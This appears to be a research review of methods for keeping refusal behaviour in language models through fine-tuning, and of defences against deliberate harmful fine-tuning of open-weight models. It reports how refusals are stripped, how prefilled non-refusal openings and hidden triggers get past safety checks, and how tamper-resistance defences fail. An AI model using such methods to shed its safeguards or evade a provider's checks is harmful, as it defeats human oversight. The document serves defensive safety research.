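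After ordinary training on 2,000 Alpaca examples, three models of 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to an average of 37.4% of test prompts. The rate was 23.1% with SAP and 26.2% when refusals were mixed into the training data. Models trained with SAP matched the reference answers about as closely as those trained normally (BLEURT scores of 0.519 and 0.516). Each SAP training step took about two and a half times as long but needed hardly any extra memory.

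The original models had a rate of 32.5%, so ordinary fine-tuning worsened it by only five points, and SAP left the models safer than they were originally. That improvement is useful, but it is not the same as preserving strong refusals. Some of it may come from the extra safety information in the 50 pairs of safe and harmful answers that SAP uses.

### Repairing the model afterwards

If a model has already lost refusals, the trainer can look for a small change that restores them without undoing the new task. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, state the problem as

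maximise harmful loss(θ) subject to task loss(θ) ≤ current task loss + 0.1

where the harmful loss measures how badly the model predicts a set of harmful examples. Their step is

Δθ = H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the harmful loss, and H is the curvature matrix of the task loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shortens the step in directions where the task loss curves sharply.

Suppose g is (1, 1), and the task loss has a curvature of 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The step is (0.01, 1), which raises the harmful loss by about 1 and the task loss by about 0.5. Following g would raise the harmful loss by 2 but the task loss by about 50.

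The full matrix H is too large to calculate, so the method estimates its effect from how gradients change over a few small steps. The 2025 version of *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that ten measurements of these changes were enough, and that three rounds of repair restored safety in every model tested.

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly with LoRA, then repaired them:

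| Model | Harmful answers before repair | Harmful answers after repair | Dolly loss, original model | Dolly loss before repair | Dolly loss after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.7% | 1.5% | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.4% | 0.0% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The repair undid roughly 8% to 14% of what the models had learned from Dolly. For two models, the loss rose by about 0.2, twice the stated limit, perhaps because the practical version of the step doesn't enforce the limit directly.

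The repair was also incomplete. When a tester started Llama 3.1 8B's answers with four words that weren't a refusal, the repaired model complied with 63.0% of harmful requests, down from 78.4% before the repair but still above the original model's 47.4%.

Bach and colleagues argue that small repairs work because fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape for harmful content almost unchanged. Losses on harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had correlations of 0.85 to 0.99, while correlations for other kinds of text varied widely. If they are right, directions chosen before training may stay useful for longer than Springer and colleagues expect. But correlation doesn't measure changes that affect all the examples equally. If fine-tuning halved the loss on every harmful example, the correlation would still be 1, even though the model would be much more likely to produce them.

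They did not compare their curvature-based method with the simplest repair, training on a few refusals. *Safety at One Shot* brought similar models back to their original attack success rate or below with a single example, so the curvature calculation may be unnecessary.

### What each method needs

A trainer's choice may depend as much on what is available as on the scores:

| Method | Needed besides the task data | Extra computation | Main assumption |
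|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in refusals | Refusals | Slight | The refusals cover the harms that matter |
| SEAL | Safe answers | A separate run to score the data, reusable | Particular examples do the damage |
| SafeGrad | 10 to 100 refusals and the original model | Nearly four times the memory and time | Conflicts show up on the sampled prompts |
| Safe LoRA and AsFT | The pretrained version of the model | Slight for Safe LoRA | The alignment direction is safe |
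| WSR-Tune | Refusals | About a quarter more time | Directions chosen at the start stay relevant |
| First-token constraint | The original model's probabilities | About one pass over the data | Refusals depend on the first few tokens |
| SAP | Paired safe and harmful answers | About 2.5 times the time per step | A small probe can redirect each step |
| Curvature-aware repair | Harmful examples | Three short rounds after training | The task leaves some directions free |

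Developers of open models often publish the pretrained version too, so Safe LoRA and AsFT can be used on many of them. Customers who fine-tune through a company's service usually have no access to weights or gradients, so they can add refusals or select data, but only the provider can use the other methods.

### Weak baselines and repeated tests

Many of these comparisons may overstate the new method's advantage because the alternatives had poor settings. Wu and colleagues ran the rival methods with default settings, and Bach and colleagues used the settings recommended in each rival's paper, which may not suit a different task. Kim, Kwak and colleagues got about as much protection from tuned settings as from mixing in refusals, so comparisons should also use tuned settings for ordinary fine-tuning.

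Yang and colleagues found that AsFT kept harmful answers low over a wider range of learning rates than mixing in refusals did. Wu and colleagues gave competing methods three times as many epochs to match SAP's training time, and SAP still did better. When Kim, Won and colleagues added WSR-Tune to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on SEAL-selected data, the ASR fell from 10.3% to 1.0% and accuracy rose. None of these tests compares a method with ordinary fine-tuning whose settings were chosen to preserve refusals at the same task accuracy.

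In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH dataset, WSR-Tune improved safety less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning alone gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.3%, and the model solved 12.1% of the test problems. WSR-Tune improved these figures to 5.6% and 13.7%. LoRA with no protection was nearly as safe, with an ASR of 5.8%, and the model solved almost twice as many problems (25.3%). Adding WSR-Tune's reparameterisation to LoRA lowered the ASR by only 1.6 points, to 4.2%, and reduced accuracy to 24.0%.

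Safe LoRA has some of the best independent support. Yang and colleagues, Bach and colleagues, and Kim, Won and colleagues all found that it reduced harmful answers, although Yang and colleagues saw this only when the data contained harmful examples. Kim, Won and colleagues also found that it lowered maths accuracy by two to three points. The results for SaLoRA are more mixed. Bach and colleagues found that it cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers from 25.5% to 8.1%, but Kim, Won and colleagues found that it slightly raised the attack success rate for both models they tested.

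Several groups have also confirmed that mixing in refusals helps, but it seemed to make Qwen and Gemma slightly less safe after maths training. SEAL's benefit reappeared for only some models, and AsFT's safety came with a large loss of accuracy that hadn't appeared in its original tests. None of these comparisons included the first-token constraint, and WSR-Tune, SAP and the curvature-aware repair seem not to have been independently tested yet.

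These methods may cause over-refusal, which their main results don't measure. The risk is probably greatest for methods that push a model to refuse more than it did originally, such as SAP or training on many added refusals. It should be smaller for the first-token constraint, which only keeps the model near its original behaviour.

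## What changes when the person fine-tuning wants a harmful model?

Methods for preserving refusals work only if the person fine-tuning wants the model to keep refusing. An honest trainer minimises the task loss subject to a safety constraint. A malicious trainer drops the constraint and minimises the harmful loss, which is the model's loss on compliant answers to harmful requests. If the malicious trainer has the weights, the developer can rely only on protection built into the model before release. So far, such protection has usually delayed attackers without stopping them.

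### The defender moves first

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) states the developer's problem, in slightly simplified form, as

minimise ASR(A(θ)) subject to usefulness(θ) ≥ u

Here θ is the weights the developer releases, A(θ) is the model after the attacker has fine-tuned it, and u is the lowest usefulness the developer will accept. An honest trainer can test the model at any point in training, but the developer has to minimise the attack success rate (ASR) of A(θ), which doesn't exist yet. Calculating that ASR would require knowing the attacker's data, objective and amount of training, which the attacker chooses after seeing θ.

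Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. If the developer could work out the attacker's best response to every set of weights θ, they could release the set for which that response does the least damage. Nobody can do this for a language model, so defences use a simpler, imaginary attacker instead.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the length of the attack. The developer can also train for longer, but only until release, after which the attacker decides how long to continue. If a defence makes every harmful training step a tenth as effective, the model may barely change in a test of fixed length, but an attacker who trains for ten times as long still gets the harmful model.

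A long enough delay would be valuable, though. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making safeguards so hard to remove that the effort is closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. An attacker would then gain little from starting with the released model.

### Four imaginary attackers

Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences and sorted them into four templates. All four include an *alignment loss*, which is the safety loss plus a capability loss that measures how badly the model performs on ordinary tasks.

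**A robust basin.** The developer trains the model to stay safe under any change δ from a limited set Δ:

minimise [largest alignment loss(θ + δ) for any δ in Δ] + λ × capability loss(θ)

This is meant to widen the safety basin. A defence called Vaccine applies the changes to the model's internal states, while VAA applies them to the weights and emphasises the safety examples on which the model does worst. The formula does not protect against changes outside Δ, and an attacker can move the model outside Δ by continuing to train it.

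**Removal of harmful information.** The developer tries to destroy whatever the model could use to produce harmful answers:

minimise alignment loss(θ) − β × harmful loss(θ) + α × R(θ)

The minus sign means the model is trained to predict harmful answers badly. R measures how much useful structure remains in the model's internal states when it reads harmful text. RepNoise, the best-known defence of this kind, pushes those states towards random noise. The formula covers only the internal states that exist during the defence, but later training can create new ones.

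**A simulated attack.** The developer attacks a copy of the model during training and penalises the result:

minimise alignment loss(θ) + λ × R(θ′), where θ′ is the model after the simulated attack

In this formula, R can penalise anything the developer doesn't want in θ′. TAR simulates an attack of several steps and trains the model to resist it at points along the way. CTRAP simulates one step and trains the model so that, after that step, it outputs a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. A real attack should therefore make the model unusable.

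**A trap.** The developer ties progress on harmful answers to a loss of general ability:

minimise alignment loss(θ) + coupling(θ)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful loss and the capability loss point in opposite directions. If their dot product is −2, one gradient-descent step on the harmful loss with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the capability loss by about 0.02. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that fine-tuning it to comply will also damage its ability to follow instructions. Both methods depend on the attacker pursuing roughly the objective that the developer expected.

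### How Booster works

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, simulate an attack of a single step. Let f be the loss on refusals of harmful requests and h the harmful loss. Booster minimises

f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w′)], where w′ = w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖

The weights w′ are those the model would have after one harmful step of length α, and the bracket is the progress that step would make. For small α, this progress is about α‖∇h(w)‖, so Booster looks for weights at which the harmful loss has a gentle slope. Each training step has four parts:

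1. Calculate ∇f(w) on a batch of harmful requests paired with refusals.
2. Calculate ∇h(w) on a batch of harmful requests paired with compliant answers.
3. Move temporarily to w′ and calculate ∇h(w′) there.
4. Return to w and take a gradient step using ∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)).

The exact gradient would also account for how w′ moves when w changes. That requires the curvature of h, which takes a lot of computation, so Booster leaves it out. Computing three gradients per step still more than tripled the time for safety training, from 0.54 to 1.86 hours, but a developer does this training only once per model.

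To see what the penalty does, suppose the model has one weight, w = 2, with harmful loss h(w) = ½w² and α = 0.1. The temporary step takes w to 1.9, and the harmful loss falls from 2 to 1.805. The slope of h is 2 at the first point and 1.9 at the second, so with λ = 5 the penalty adds 0.5 to the gradient. Gradient descent then lowers w towards zero, where h is flat. But the harmful loss is also zero there, which means the model predicts harmful answers perfectly. In Booster, only the refusal loss f keeps w away from zero.

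The experiments show signs of the same tension. Models trained with Booster began fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than models with ordinary safety training, but that loss then fell more slowly. Results also varied with λ, the weight of the penalty. After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, a Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 27.0% of test prompts with λ = 0, 8.3% with λ = 5 and 77.2% with λ = 100. Huang and colleagues suspect that a very heavy penalty prevents the model from learning to refuse properly during safety training.

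At its default settings, Booster worked well in its designers' main test. It reduced the rate of harmful answers from 33.7% to 8.3%, with no loss of accuracy in classifying sentiment. But the protection weakened as the customer's dataset grew:

| Fine-tuning examples | Harmful answers, ordinary safety training | Harmful answers, Booster |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 8.3% |
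| 1,500 | 63.9% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 75.3% | 50.9% |

On this test, the Booster model was about as harmful after 2,000 examples as the other model was after 1,000, so the defence roughly doubled the number of examples needed to reach that level of harmfulness.

### When the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether other defences also fade. They applied six of them (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and a method based on unlearning) to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then continued the same harmful fine-tuning, at three intensities, well beyond the point where harmfulness first rose, and measured each model 21 times along the way. This gave 72 runs on defended models, plus comparison runs on the undefended originals.

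In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average, with rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. Each run used only one random seed, so the smallest rises may be due to chance.

By the end of the most intense version of the attack, the defences had made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 8B. The six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

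The attacker also wants a capable model, because a harmful model that can't answer ordinary questions may not be much use. Some defences were worse than others at preventing the attacker from getting one. The harmfulness score of Llama 2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its accuracy on general questions also rose, from 45.1% to 53.7%. Qwen3 with VAA ended with a harmfulness score of 0.241, but its accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, which is about what guessing would achieve.

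VAA held on only one model, Zephyr 7B, whose harmfulness score never exceeded 0.069. But the defence also made the model worse at answering general questions. Before any attack, the protected model answered 42.5% of them correctly, compared with 66.4% for the original. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that they can't say whether the protection would have survived a longer attack.

They tested no defence based on removing harmful information, and they didn't adapt the attack to each defence. The results for Booster don't contradict the claims of Huang and colleagues, who built it for hosted services, where most of a customer's data may be harmless. A developer who releases weights can't assume that an attacker's data will be mostly harmless.

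### Can the developer simulate a longer attack?

An obvious response is to make the imaginary attacker stronger. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduces a method called PATCHER, which runs a long simulated attack on a copy of the model and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model to minimise

α × safety loss(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × safety loss(θ)

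The model therefore learns to refuse both before and after the simulated attack. Running a new long attack at every training step would take too much compute, so PATCHER reuses each δ for many steps.

After real attacks on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PATCHER gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) than ordinary safety training in all nine comparisons. The benefit varied a lot. In the best case the ASR fell from 56.0% to 18.2%, and in another it fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Booster beat ordinary safety training in three of the nine comparisons, all by small margins, and TAR did worse in all nine.

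The theory behind PATCHER also suggests why the attacker keeps an advantage. Let T_train be the length of the simulated attack and T_test the length of the real one. If T_train is no longer than T_test and the learning rate η is small, the relative error in the developer's training gradient is at most about

η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)]

M₋ and M₊ bound the curvature of the harmful and safety losses, and G bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safety gradient. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term, but the first grows with the length of the real attack even if the developer predicts that length exactly. The actual error may be much smaller than this upper bound. The paper reports that PATCHER remained effective against attacks of several lengths, though Zloczower and colleagues did not test it.

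### A wider search for weaknesses

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Two of the nine were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. For each pair of model and method, they searched for the version of the method that produced the highest StrongREJECT score without reducing the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth.

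Without that limit on lost accuracy, the search could turn Qwen3 8B into a model that looked very harmful but whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had dropped from 59% to 18%. Even with the limit, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Larger size also gave no protection in preliminary tests of one attack, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

Of the published defended models, the one trained with TAR resisted best, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. However, its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of the drop came from failing to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

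Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences into three models. Booster, SDD and two others left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. Booster seems to do what its designers intended when the attacker is weak. Once the researchers had tuned its settings, it cut Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, no configuration of the two defences they tuned brought the score below 0.82.

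Published claims of resistance to harmful fine-tuning need careful reading. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while outside testers put the best result at several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives a figure of several hundred steps for methods that try to remove dangerous capabilities.

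Some features that make a defence pleasant to use may also make it easy to undo. *HARC* (2026) describes a defence that changes only a small set of directions in the model's internal states, which helps it avoid over-refusal and preserve general ability. When its designers fine-tuned the defended model on harmful data, its refusals collapsed about as quickly as an ordinary model's. Methods that altered more of the model lasted longer, but one refused nearly all the harmless test requests that resembled harmful ones.

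### Safety Anchor and the final layer

*Safety Anchor* tries to find a point that harmful training can't get around. An attacker can work around a constraint on one layer by changing later layers. After the model's final internal state, the only remaining step scores each possible next token by multiplying that state by a list of numbers for the token. The defence keeps this step fixed.

The provider of a hosted service chooses a few harmful prompts, called anchors, and records the original model's final state at the end of each one. During fine-tuning, it minimises

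task loss(θ) + λ × average of ‖state(x; θ) − state(x; θ₀)‖²

where the average covers the anchors x, and θ₀ is the original model. This resembles the first-token constraint from the previous section, because the state at the end of a prompt determines the first token of the answer. The difference is that Safety Anchor applies the constraint to harmful prompts instead of the customer's data.

The reported results are strong. These are averages over four tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning on partly harmful data:

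| Method | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.7% | 78.1 |
| Booster | 62.3% | 73.7 |
| First-token constraint | 25.1% | 76.0 |
| Safety Anchor | 5.7% | 78.2 |

In a separate test on one task, a single anchor reduced harmful answers from 67.8% to about 6%. Moving the constraint from the last layer to two layers earlier raised the rate from 5.8% to 55.9%. The protection also lasted through much longer training than the other methods withstood, which is the kind of test that Zloczower and colleagues recommend.

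*Safety Anchor* overstates its protection in its ICML 2026 summary, which says the model stays safe "no matter how its internal settings are altered". The penalty is part of the provider's training loss, so it binds customers of a hosted service, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. Even in a hosted service, the penalty covers only the start of an answer. A useful further test would be whether the model still refuses when its answer begins with something other than a refusal.

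No independent group seems to have tested Safety Anchor yet. *SLDR* (2026), published in October, compares its defence with six other methods, but not with Safety Anchor. Neither Zloczower and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues included it. Booster's record is a reason for caution, since its designers found that, with a different model, it cut the average rate of harmful answers on the same four tasks from 30.0% to 14.6%.

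### Who controls the training?

Whether a defence can work depends on who sets the training objective and who can check the finished model:

| Who is fine-tuning | Who sets the objective | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest user with the weights | The user | The user |
| Honest customer of a hosted service | The customer chooses the data and the provider chooses the loss | Both |
| Malicious customer of a hosted service | The customer chooses the data and the provider chooses the loss | The provider |
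| Malicious holder of open weights | The attacker | Only the attacker |

An honest user with the weights can apply any of the safety-preserving methods, test the model and repair it if necessary. The main danger is that they don't know they need to. Nothing forces them to check, and if the model does well at its new task, they may see no sign that it has stopped refusing harmful requests.

An honest customer of a hosted service has less control, but the provider can add a safety constraint for every customer at once. The two mostly want the same things. When they disagree, as when a security company wants detailed answers about malware, they can negotiate over what the model should do.

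A malicious customer gets the same constraint but chooses data to defeat it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the SaLoRA defence can work very well for honest customers but give little protection against dishonest ones. After harmless fine-tuning with SaLoRA, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests, up from 82% before fine-tuning. When a small share of the data was openly harmful, the attack success rate was 84% with SaLoRA and at least 94% with ordinary LoRA.

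Other defences do better when the provider runs the training. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) reports that its method cut the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 90% compared with ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a model that had learned during pretraining to reflect on safety kept a low ASR under adversarial fine-tuning, while the ASR of two comparison models rose above 75%. However, the researchers had mixed about 30 of each model's own chat-training examples into the attacker's data, which a provider can do but an attacker with the weights has no reason to do.

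The provider can also test the finished model and refuse to make it available, but such tests can miss harmful behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. In an experiment for *Safety Anchor*, an ordinarily fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of prompts in normal use and 65.7% when a hidden trigger was present. With Safety Anchor, the rate with the trigger was 4.7%. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that existing safeguards on hosted fine-tuning do not reliably prevent deliberate misuse.

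A provider can improve its safeguards after an attack, close the customer's account and withdraw the model, but a developer can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights. Better optimisation by the developer doesn't change that, because the attacker is optimising for a different goal.

### Planning for a model without refusals

If an attacker can remove the refusals from an open model, the developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI tried to find out before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe playing the part of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

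The researchers first removed the model's refusals. Its refusal rate for unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

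The worst-case gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, another open model, with web browsing. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 and improved little with the extra training. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

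Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk, partly because other open models were already about as capable in biology. They hadn't fine-tuned those models the way they fine-tuned gpt-oss, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But a real attacker might have better data or tools, and could make gpt-oss more capable than they found.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with existing models. Suppose every new open model scores two points higher than the best one available. No single release looks important, but after ten releases the score has risen by 20 points. They therefore recommend judging the absolute risk as well as the increase.

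The reassuring result for gpt-oss is also weak evidence about later models. Hossain and colleagues note that leading developers of closed models have warned that their systems may be crossing dangerous thresholds, and that open models are only several months behind. If so, the same test could produce a much more worrying result for a newer open model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. Few developers seem to do this, or at least to publish the results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says its authors knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with such tests reported before release. Most developers therefore publish a refusal rate for the released model, which may be a very poor guide to what an attacker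 could do with it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Safety training leaves a model's harmful knowledge largely in place. A more ambitious approach is to filter dangerous material, such as detailed virology, from the pretraining data. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing knowledge as well as remove its refusals.

The evidence on how well filtering pretraining data works is mixed. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, roughly halving the material from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose biology data hadn't been reduced this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. Halving some of the data may be too small a change to matter.

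A stricter filter seemed to do better in the earlier work Deep Ignorance, where a filtered model relearned dangerous biology more slowly than an unfiltered one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the filtered model's missing knowledge fully explains this. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that the speed of relearning also depends on how the weights represent the model.

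A model that starts with no information about a subject won't necessarily be slow to learn it. Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and the loss is ½(w − 1)², so the correct value is 1. The starting weight contains no information about the correct value, but a single gradient step at a learning rate of 1 reaches it exactly. At a learning rate of 0.01, getting halfway takes about 70 steps.

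In real networks, different sets of weights can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues converted the filtered model to an equivalent form that learned faster. After the same amount of training, the converted model correctly answered 69.3% of the biology questions it was trained on, compared with 58.5% for the original filtered model and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They infer that filtering may provide "little to no" resistance to tampering.

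That conclusion seems too strong. On questions that weren't used in training, the converted model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, but the gap could be noise because there were only three runs of each. The comparison also pairs a faster form of the filtered model with the original form of the unfiltered one. A fairer test would use the fastest form of each. Rosati and colleagues have good reason to say that missing knowledge can't guarantee slow relearning, but filtering might still make an attack harder in practice.
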